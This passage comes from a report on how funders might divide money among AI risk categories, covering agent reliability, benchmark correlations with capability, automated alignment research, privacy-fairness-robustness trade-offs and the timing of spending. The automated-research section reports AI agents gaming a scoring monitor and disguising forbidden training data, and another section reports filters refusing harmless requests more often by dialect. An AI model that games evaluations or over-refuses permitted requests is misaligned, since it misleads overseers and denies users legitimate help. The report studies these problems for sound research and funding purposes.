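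Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole industry, and developers keep releasing new models. They also used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and another might have made the same models more reliable. They left safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get an excellent score.

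The study measures the problem without testing any remedy, but it suggests some cheap places to start. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the sound tasks, nearly every agent's predictability score improved, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Paying people to repair benchmarks is cheap compared with training a model, and every developer can use the repaired benchmarks. Testing for reliability does multiply the cost of an evaluation, since the five repeats and five rewordings alone require ten runs per task, while most benchmarks use one.

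Better predictability is worth more when an agent has more freedom to act. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. When an equally accurate agent issues refunds unattended, each mistake causes a loss, so its owner gains much more from knowing in advance which 10% of its decisions will be wrong.

### What commercial progress would fix anyway

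A grant prevents no harm if developers would soon have solved the problem without it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify such problems by checking whether models that are better at general tasks also get better safety scores. They combined twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark across models. A correlation near 100% means that the most capable models are also the safest by that measure, while a negative correlation means that they tend to score worse.

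| Property tested | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Calibration, measured by the gap between confidence and accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
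| Calibration, measured by squared error on each prediction | Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) |

On these figures, a funder in 2024 had little reason to pay for work on common misconceptions, since larger models made fewer such mistakes anyway. But more capable models were not consistently less biased, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, grew worse as models improved.

The two rows on calibration show how much the results depend on the choice of measure. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a developer can improve it just by training a more accurate model. Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the Brier score for the predictability part of their overall score. If it tracks accuracy among agents too, part of any rise in "reliability" reflects higher accuracy, which makes the slow progress of the overall score even more disappointing.

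Ren and colleagues studied a few dozen models that are now old, and a weak correlation with capability doesn't prove that a problem needs charitable money. In 2024 they found that the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was almost unrelated to its accuracy. But Rabanser and colleagues found clear improvement in calibration by 2026, and suspect that developers trained for it on purpose. Commercial progress can therefore solve a problem either as a by-product of more capable models or because customers want it solved enough for developers to work on it directly.

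Customers have wanted consistent agents for years and still don't have them, so demand alone does not guarantee that developers will produce them. Developers have even less commercial reason to prevent weapons-related jailbreaks, because many of the people protected are not customers. Anthropic built classifiers to block them anyway, but a less cautious competitor could save the money. Rules or outside testing are therefore more useful here than another research grant to a developer that already has the technique.

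### Automated research and its effect on returns

AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents tried to fix one fault at a time in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and spent about half an hour training the model on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. They could work for up to 48 hours. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

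The ten faults included social bias, privacy violations, unsupported claims, jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, so cheaper research of this kind could also change the returns on spending in the present-harm categories. For all ten, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Sycophancy, a problem that grew with capability in 2024, was among the ten faults and responded to training aimed at it.

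For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods and submit about 150, while people had one attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct.

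The price difference is harder to dismiss. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $128, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. Neither total includes the cost of the processors that trained the models or of building the benchmarks.

Those omissions limit how far returns can rise. Suppose fixing a fault costs $100,000, of which $20,000 goes to building a reliable test, $60,000 to finding a method, and $20,000 to checking that it works in practice. If finding a method becomes as cheap as the agents' hourly rate suggests, that step costs $1,600 and the total falls to $41,600. The same budget then fixes 2.4 times as many faults, although finding a method is more than 37 times cheaper. Nearly all the remaining cost is for tests and checks, where extra money would now do the most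 good.

Good tests may be hard to build for the faults that matter most. Some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and without one the agents have nothing to improve. Others appear only when an AI system works for days, so each trial takes far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these harder faults. They also did not check whether their improvements last through extensive further training.

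Checking also becomes more important when the researchers are machines. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

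Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if the agents are honest, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check. Developers would then release a system they wrongly believed they had made safe. The ten faults avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can use fixed tests to check whether a method works. For the same reason, success on them is weak evidence about problems without such tests.

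Automated research now lets a developer improve a score on an existing benchmark for a few hundred dollars plus computing time, so funders gain less by paying for that work. Grants are better spent on new benchmarks, tests kept secret from developers, and independent checks on systems in use. If nobody funds these, spending on easily measured faults will soon bring diminishing returns, but money will keep going to them because they have scores to improve.

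## How work in one category helps or hinders another

Spending on one category of risk can reduce or increase the harm in another, an effect called a spillover. For example, a hospital that pays to protect its patients' records can end up with a model that diagnoses some of those patients less accurately. Planners who budget for the six categories as if they were independent ignore spillovers and can rank projects in the wrong order.

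### Privacy protection costs small groups the most accuracy

Differential privacy, which limits how much any training example can change a model and adds random noise, usually lowers accuracy. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that the loss can fall mainly on groups with few training examples. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A model trained with it (ε = 6.23) recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

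Each training step used 256 images, and only two or three of them were 8s. Because the model had seen so few, each 8 called for a large correction, and the privacy method shrinks any correction above a fixed limit. The limit was 1, so a correction of size 11, the average for common digits late in training, kept 9% of its size, while one of size 110, the average for 8s, kept less than 1%. The method then adds noise, which hides most of what remains. Shrinking alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so the combination caused the damage. Training for longer weakened the privacy guarantee without closing the accuracy gap.

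Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify gender using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Differential privacy reduced the model's accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

Later tests show that the effect is common but not universal. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that the smaller group does not always lose more accuracy, because the loss also depends on how complex each group's data are. Other researchers suggested that the gap arises when developers reuse training settings chosen for ordinary models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested that idea on six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). Differential privacy widened the accuracy gap on four of them. Choosing new settings narrowed the gap on two of the four and removed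 it on only one. Trying out settings on private data also reveals a little about those data.

Starting from a model already trained on other data seems to help more. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) adapted a model trained on public photographs to read chest X-rays. On one dataset, with ε = 8, it ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 89.2% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without privacy and 50% for guessing. Its gaps between groups were no larger than those of the model trained without privacy.

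In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used a stricter guarantee (ε of at most 1) and 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table shows the same kind of score. The age gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served of three age bands.

| What the model learned from first | Age gap without privacy | Age gap with privacy | Worst group's score with privacy | Worst group's loss from privacy |
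|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled chest X-rays | 3.9 | 4.4 | 78.2 | 5.9 |
| Labelled chest X-rays, with privacy | 6.1 | 7.2 | 69.7 | 9.3 |
| Unlabelled everyday images | 5.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 | 15.6 |
| Labelled everyday images | 6.6 | 6.2 | 61.3 | 17.7 |
| Nothing | 4.8 | 3.6 | 49.8 | 11.4 |

The worst group's score is a better guide for choosing a model than the age gap. The last model has the narrowest gap because its predictions are guesses for patients of every age. The first model clearly has the best worst-group score, but it was trained on 153,255 other X-rays without protecting those patients' privacy. Protecting them too lowers the worst group's score by another 8.5 points.

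The method can also give people in a small group weaker privacy protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each person in a set of face photographs, where a higher ε means weaker protection. The average ε was 35% higher in the group with the lowest accuracy than in the group with the highest. A newer method in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) evens out the privacy risk with a slight loss of accuracy, but leaves existing accuracy gaps in place.

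Work on bias can weaken privacy. *SoK*, a survey of how defences interact (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), reports that models trained to treat groups equally memorise some records from minority groups, which makes those records easier to detect. How much this matters for each group is still unclear. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) calls the combined effect of fairness and privacy methods "poorly understood".

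### Training against attacks

Developers can make an image classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports the effects of this training on a classifier for a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Errors on unaltered pictures of cats and dogs, which were already hard to classify, rose much more than errors on cars and ships. The training also gave less protection against attacks on pictures of cats and dogs.

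*GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that accuracy under attack varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that giving the weak classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Researchers have since proposed at least half a dozen other remedies and were still publishing new ones in 2026.

These experiments involved cats and cars rather than demographic groups, so they are weak evidence about discrimination. They are still a reason to report robustness separately for each group of people, because the average could rise while one group gains almost nothing. Duddu and colleagues note that this kind of training also affects privacy, because it widens the difference between how a model responds to its training records and how it responds to new ones. That helps an attacker work out whose records the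 model was trained on.

### Measuring bias requires sensitive data

Suppose 500 of 1,000 job applicants have a disability, and hiring software advances 300 of the 1,000. It might advance 150 people from each group, or 180 without a disability and 120 with one. The impact ratio is 1 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, but an auditor who doesn't know which applicants have a disability can't tell the two cases apart.

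European data-protection law forbids organisations from processing data on health, ethnicity or political opinions unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so an employer can test for bias by sex more easily than for bias by disability. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed restricted data to find and correct bias. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment also widens the exception for both developers and the organisations that use their systems, but the processing must still be "strictly necessary" for detecting and reducing bias.

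The people whom bias audits are meant to protect would also suffer most from a leak of the audit data. The European Disability Forum (2026) objected to making sensitive data easier to process for this reason, arguing that lawmakers should have placed stronger duties on developers instead. The EU's data-protection bodies took a middle position in January, recommending a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, National Law Review reports.

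An audit often needs less data than this dispute suggests. If the true selection rate for disabled applicants is 24%, a random sample of 100 of them gives an estimate within about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives one within about 3. A large employer could therefore ask only a sample of applicants whether they are disabled, keep the answers from the hiring team, and delete them after the audit.

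Developers can sometimes train a fairer model without sensitive labels. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) grouped medical images by appearance and trained a model to perform evenly across those groups. On their own benchmark, the method gave the best results across demographic groups. They needed demographic labels to measure this, so developers using the method can train with less sensitive data but still need some for testing.

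### Filters that refuse some people more than others

A stricter filter blocks more dangerous requests and also more harmless ones. It can refuse some users far more often than its average refusal rate suggests. For example, if 5% of users write in a certain dialect, and a filter refuses 0.5% of their harmless requests but only 0.05% of harmless requests overall, it refuses their harmless requests about nineteen times as often as everyone else's.

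In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts containing tweets in African American English and 39% of those containing tweets in standard English. After training meant to reduce bias, it refused 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap shrank slightly in percentage points, but the model now refused prompts with African American English almost twice as often as those with standard English. Many of these refusals may have been reasonable, since the model usually objected to judging or profiling a person. Two other models refused almost none of the prompts.

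Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found the opposite pattern in two other models. They collected over 24,000 answers to the same sentence-completion tasks, varying only how the user asked. Users who said they were Black got more refusals. When the request was written in African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers contained more negative content, especially about politics and religion. The dialect prompts were imitations, so native speakers might get different results. A team that measured only refusals would conclude that the models served dialect users better, even though the safeguards protected those users less.

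*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2's safeguards react to particular English words. If so, the same defect causes unfair refusals in English and could let attackers bypass the safeguards in other languages. Testing safeguards in more languages would then both reduce bias and improve security.

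### Spending that serves several categories

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list problems that both AI ethics and AI safety study, though the two communities rarely work on them together. These include flawed benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, poor records of training data, and changed conditions. Money spent on these problems can reduce harm in several categories.

Evaluation is the simplest example of work in one category helping another. A developer that already runs a robustness test can break the results down by group to test for bias with little extra work. Developers can also use interpretability to find that a diagnosis model relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, which is a robustness problem, or that a lending model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. But detailed explanations can also leak information. They tend to fit training records better than new ones, according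 to Duddu and colleagues, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Developers can limit this risk by giving the most detailed explanations only to auditors.

Access control, which limits the data and computers a person or agent can reach, might have helped in both of OpenAI's incidents, the leaked user images and the break-in at Hugging Face. Records of where each training file came from help a developer find data that someone wants deleted, notice which groups are missing from the data, and trace a file an attacker planted. With a shared incident log, one team can learn of warnings that another has already seen, such as those at OpenAI before the break-in.

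The case for these investments is based more on reasoning than on measured reductions in harm. They are easy to underfund when each category has its own budget. Suppose an incident log costs $600,000 and would prevent $400,000 of harm in each of three categories. No single team would buy it, although it would prevent $1.2 million of harm in total. An organisation can avoid this by paying for such tools from a shared budget.

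### How a robustness fix can reduce bias

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites findings that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients, and that the gaps measured at one hospital may not hold at another. Overall performance can also change between hospitals. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested models on X-rays from a German hospital, most of them from intensive care. Their best starting model scored 83.5 after private training on that hospital's images, but 66.2 when trained on the other four datasets instead. These scores are averages over all patients, so they do not show which patients were most affected.

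An invented example shows how such a failure can affect some groups more than others. A model misses 10% of disease on images from a fixed X-ray machine and 30% on images from a portable one, which staff use for patients who can't leave their beds. The first hospital has only fixed machines, so the model misses 10% of disease in patients of every age and passes its bias audit. The second hospital uses portable machines for 60% of patients over seventy and 10% of younger ones. There the model misses 22% of disease in the older group (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%) and 12% in the younger group.

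Training the model on portable images could reduce this gap between older and younger patients. If it cut the miss rate on those images to 15%, the model would miss 13% of disease in older patients and 10.5% in younger ones. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2.5 without using patients' ages in training. Adjusting the model for age at the first hospital could not have prevented the gap, because there was no gap there to correct.

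### A spillover table

The table by Duddu and colleagues is a useful model for recording these effects. For each defence and risk, it marks whether the defence increases the risk, decreases it, or has an effect that nobody has studied. A budget also needs the size of each effect, but it should still mark the unstudied ones so that they aren't counted as zero.

Suppose a hospital group can afford one of two $1 million projects for its diagnosis model. The first would retrain the model with differential privacy, and the second would test and repair it at new hospitals. The figures in the table are invented. They show the harm prevented in millions of dollars, with a minus sign for added harm.

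| Category | Private training | Testing at new hospitals | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.0 | −0.1 | Own tests for the first; guess for the second |
| Robustness | −0.4 | 2.2 | Guess for the first; own tests for the second |
| Bias | −0.8 | 0.7 | Published experiments for the first; small trial for the second |
| Predictability | Not studied | 0.3 | Guess |
| Misinformation and security | Not studied | Not studied | None |
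| Total of the known effects | 1.8 | 3.1 | |

Private training is worth more than testing if each is judged only by its own category ($3.0 million versus $2.2 million). Including the effects on other categories lowers the value of private training to $1.8 million and raises that of testing to $3.1 million.

Since the spillovers are less certain than the main effects, the hospital group should check how small they can be before private training becomes the better choice again. If their true size is a fraction w of the estimates, private training prevents 3.0 − 1.2w and testing prevents 2.2 + 0.9w. The two are equal when w is about 0.38, so testing is the better choice as long as the spillovers are at least two-fifths of their estimated size. If the managers doubt that they are that large, a small study of the effect on bias, the largest spillover, would be worth paying for before they decide.

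As with incidents, the table should list each effect once, in the category where the harm occurs. Otherwise the robustness and bias teams could both claim the $0.7 million reduction in harm from bias.

### Projects that claim to help with everything

Counting spillovers also gives people a reason to claim them. Suppose a supplier offers the same hospital group an "AI trust dashboard" for $1 million and says it will prevent $600,000 of harm in each of the six categories. The supplier has tested none of these claims, and each is too small to attract much scrutiny. But they add up to $3.6 million, which makes the dashboard look better than both projects in the table.

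A vague claim is also easy to confirm afterwards. Demelius and colleagues found that, on the same data, differential privacy could worsen one measure of fairness and leave another unchanged. On a dataset for predicting income, for example, the gap in accuracy grew, while the gap in a ranking score like the one used for the X-rays did not. Someone who can choose the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that improved. If a useless product has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to work on each of twenty independent measures, it has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

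A funder can prevent this by asking each applicant to name one main category, the measure they will use, and the improvement they expect. The project should be worth funding for that result alone, or for that result plus spillovers the applicant has agreed in advance to measure. The funder can list other claimed benefits in the table as "not studied" and leave them out of the total. Shared tools, such as an incident log, may not be worth their cost in any one category, so for these the funder can ask for a test in at least two categories and pay for a small trial first.

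## Choosing between present harms and later ones

Many grants help either people whom AI systems harm this year or people whom later systems may harm. A funder comparing such grants has to decide when to spend and how much weight to give later harms. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. A funder who cares as much about a harm in 2040 as about one next year may still hold money back, because researchers will know more by 2035. Funders may also start ten-year projects now even if they care much less about harms in 2040.

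Experts also seem to judge how far away advanced AI is separately from whether catastrophic AI risks deserve concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. While 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may expect catastrophe from less capable systems, or think the danger is serious but distant. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks.

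### Why early dates deserve extra work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, all else equal, funders should work earlier and favour risks that might come early. He was writing about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but the reasoning applies to any problem with an uncertain deadline. If the deadline comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra contribution matters more.

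His model assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, and an extra million is worth ten times as much at the lower level. In its simplest form:

value of extra work aimed at a date ∝ chance that the problem arrives then / total work done by then

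Suppose the world will need a reliable way to keep AI agents within their instructions either by 2032 (a 20% chance) or by 2050 (an 80% chance), and that funders and developers will have spent $2 billion on the problem by 2032 or $20 billion by 2050. We can score an extra million dollars aimed at either date by dividing the date's probability by the billions spent by then, which gives 0.20 / 2 = 0.10 for 2032 and 0.80 / 20 = 0.04 for 2050. The extra million should therefore go to work aimed at 2032, even though that date is only a quarter as likely.

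Expected future funding can reverse this result. Leicht predicts in *The Flood* that many employees of frontier developers will soon become very rich as their companies go public, and that some will spend heavily on AI safety policy. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If new donors raised the 2032 total to $5 billion and left the 2050 total unchanged, both dates would score 0.04. But Leicht warns that Washington has too few organisations ready to use the money well. Money that nobody can spend usefully before the deadline shouldn't count towards the total.

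Cotton-Barratt applied the model by asking colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare human-level AI arriving within 20 years with it arriving in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if aimed at early arrival.

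He then assumed that work done now attracts more work later, so that a 1% increase today stays a 1% increase for good. Total future work then drops out of the calculation, and the work each problem has already received matters instead. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. His colleagues' individual estimates varied so much that, in the first model, combining the lowest gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The exercise shows that a low probability is not enough reason to dismiss an early date, but it can't determine how to divide a budget.

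### How the forecast changes the answer

Forecasters in 2026 disagree by almost two decades about when general AI will arrive. In July, the forecasting website Metaculus listed October 2032 as its users' forecast for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with a record of accurate forecasts. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Its dates also assume that this happens before 2100.

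The table repeats the calculation for agents, with $2 billion spent by 2032 or $20 billion by 2050, and varies the chance of the early date.

| Chance that the need comes by 2032 | Score for work aimed at 2032 | Score for work aimed at 2050 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.040 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.5 |

A funder who takes the Metaculus date to mean a 50% chance of arrival by 2032 should use the first row and aim almost entirely at 2032. One who accepts a median of 2050 might still put the chance of arrival by 2032 at 5% or 10%, and would then divide the money more evenly or favour the later date. The two dates are equally good targets when the chance of arrival by 2032 is about 9%.

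### Which work to do first, and what can wait

The main reason for delay, which Ord (2014) calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on one danger may learn that another was worse, that a different part of the problem mattered, or that commercial researchers would have done the work anyway. Calibration may be an example of such work, since developers seem to have improved it themselves.

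Ord thinks some work is nevertheless more valuable early:

- finding out whether current efforts are heading in the wrong direction, and changing course;
- training people and making organisations more effective;
- attracting money and workers, who can then attract others;
- starting research whose stages must follow one another, as the storeys of a building do.

He is least sure about the last of these. He considers it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of its later value, while early work on growth or direction has ten times as much value. These are rough judgements, and he made them when surveys suggested human-level AI would arrive around 2040 or 2050.

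The sooner a funder expects harm, the less time training has to produce useful work. Suppose a programme to train security engineers takes one researcher-year now and adds half a researcher-year of work every year from 2029. By the end of 2030, it has only replaced the researcher-year it used. By the end of 2032 it has added two researcher-years in total, and by the end of 2050 eleven. A funder who expects harm by 2030 should therefore hire people who already have the skills.

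Better information can also be worth waiting for. For example, a method for making today's agents stop safely when a task is impossible might have a 40% chance of working on the systems that matter later. If the funder waits until 2030 and studies newer systems first, that chance rises to 80%, but there is a 30% chance that the harm comes before then. Waiting therefore has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of success, compared with 40% for acting now. Acting now would be better if the chance of the harm coming first were above 50%.

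In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue against waiting because they believe being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. They don't quantify the harm in either case, but they suggest a way to limit the burden of acting early. Governments could write rules now that take effect automatically when AI systems reach specified capabilities, so developers would face the strictest duties only if progress were fast.

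Waiting has no such advantage for harms already under way, because later spending cannot prevent this year's frauds or give this year's rejected applicants a fair hearing. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning therefore also supports work on present harms where other people's spending leaves a gap.

### Discounting

Economists often count future costs for less than present ones by applying a discount rate:

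present value = future harm / (1 + annual rate)^years

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, $100 million of harm in 2050, 24 years from now, counts as $49 million today. At 1%, it counts as $79 million. The same harm 200 years away counts as about $270,000 at 3% and $14 million at 1%.

A funder might discount later harms because money invested now could pay for more protection later. Cotton-Barratt mentions another reason, that some other disaster might make the protection useless. Neither reason implies that a person's suffering matters less because it happens later, a view many philosophers reject. A funder who agrees with them should use a lower discount rate for deaths and injuries than for ordinary financial costs.

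Over the time spans in most AI forecasts, the discount rate gets more attention than it warrants. At 3% a year, moving a harm from now to 2050 roughly halves its weight, while raising its probability from 10% to 50% multiplies its weight by five. Discounting decides the comparison only when most of the people at risk would live centuries from now.

### Numbers, wrongs and doubtful estimates

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that on many moral theories, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value because so many people could still be born. If ten trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. A funder who accepts this argument would rarely pay for a bias audit unless it also reduced a much larger danger.

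Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, replies that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming. For example, if every century carries a 10% chance of extinction, humanity will survive nine more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to ten. Preventing extinction now has vast value only if later centuries will be much safer, better or more populous than this one.

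Other writers think that the people AI systems are wronging now have the first claim on money and attention. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell took this position in March 2023, in response to an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models. They argued that the choices of the people and companies deploying these systems are already causing real harm, and that regulation should address those choices. On this view, an employer whose software unlawfully rejects older applicants owes them a remedy, even if it funds research on safer models.

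The argument is strong for compensation and legal duties but weaker for prevention. Nobody can name the applicants a biased product will reject next year or the victims of a cyberattack in 2032, and most of those future victims are already alive. Bengio and colleagues also deny that society has to choose, since present and emerging risks often have similar causes and remedies. Their point helps when one project reduces both kinds of risk, but a funder with $1 million and two separate projects still has to choose.

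Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 for combining each estimate of a project's impact with what experience suggests about similar projects, and giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose a typical $1 million grant prevents $1 million of harm, give or take $1 million. An analyst estimates that a fraud project would prevent $3 million, with the same margin, and that a project on future AI would prevent $100 million, give or take $100 million. If the weight of each figure falls with the square of its margin, the combined estimate is $2 million for the fraud project and about $1.01 million for the AI project.

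The weakness is the assumption about typical grants, which makes a project a hundred times better than average look practically impossible. If a few such projects exist, the funder will miss them. But the method correctly prevents an analyst from winning an argument just by writing down a larger and less certain number.

### Dividing the budget among moral outlooks

A funder who finds several of these views plausible can divide the budget among them before choosing any projects. Karnofsky set out this approach, called worldview diversification, in 2016 at what is now Coefficient Giving. A foundation with $10 million might assign $4 million to a view on which only people alive today count, $3 million to one on which future generations also count, and $3 million to one on which people being wronged come first. Each share then goes to the best projects by that view's standard. Without the division,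 the whole budget would usually go to the view with the largest estimated benefits, even if the foundation thought that view had only a 30% chance of being right.

The main objection to fixed shares is that they have no firm basis. If the foundation can compare a gain under one outlook with a gain under another, it could use that comparison to choose projects directly. If it can't, it has no reason to prefer a share of $4 million to one of $2 million. Fixed shares can also waste money when one outlook's share is more than its good projects need and good projects under another go unfunded.

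Lending money between shares and reviewing the division each year would reduce the waste. Setting the shares would still take judgement, but so does setting the weights in any single formula, where a small change can also move much of the budget. Diversification at least makes the judgement visible. It also spreads the money over more areas, which suits diminishing returns.

### How much to spend in total

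In its main version, the most detailed economic proposal, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), counts only people already alive. It starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head.

What society should pay also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's approximation is:

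share of GDP to spend each year ≈ value of the removable risk − 1 / (effectiveness × years)

This example assumes a 0.5% risk of extinction ten years from now, half of which money could remove. Remaining life at that point is worth about 120 years of present consumption, so the removable risk is worth 0.005 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.30, or 30% of a year's GDP. If spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, the second term is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.20. The difference is 10% of GDP a year for ten years, and solving the full model gives 8.3%. The table shows how the result changes from a baseline with a 1% risk.

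| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Danger in 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people also count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5 |

When a danger is more distant, society spends a smaller share of GDP on it each year but more in total, because the spending lasts longer. Spending 16.9% a year for five years adds up to about 85% of one year's GDP, while spending 10.2% a year for twenty years adds up to about twice one year's GDP.

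Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal share of GDP averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Jones had to assume the ranges for effectiveness, since nobody has measured how much existential risk a billion dollars removes. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 550 times the $566 million that Manifund's listed funders gave in 2025, and far more than existing organisations could absorb. Jones's result is therefore a good reason to increase spending, but it is of little help in deciding how much to spend next year.

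Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly high figure. They calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it is only 1%. That is the most society should pay for complete protection, which is not currently available.

Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety and ethical use. VentureBeat reported the call in October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the journal *Science* published the final paper in May 2024. The fraction was based on a judgement about the stakes, not a calculation. The proposal also doesn't specify how to divide the money among risks. The paper's list of research problems includes bias, robustness and testing for dangerous abilities, so a company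 could reach a third with many different mixes of work.

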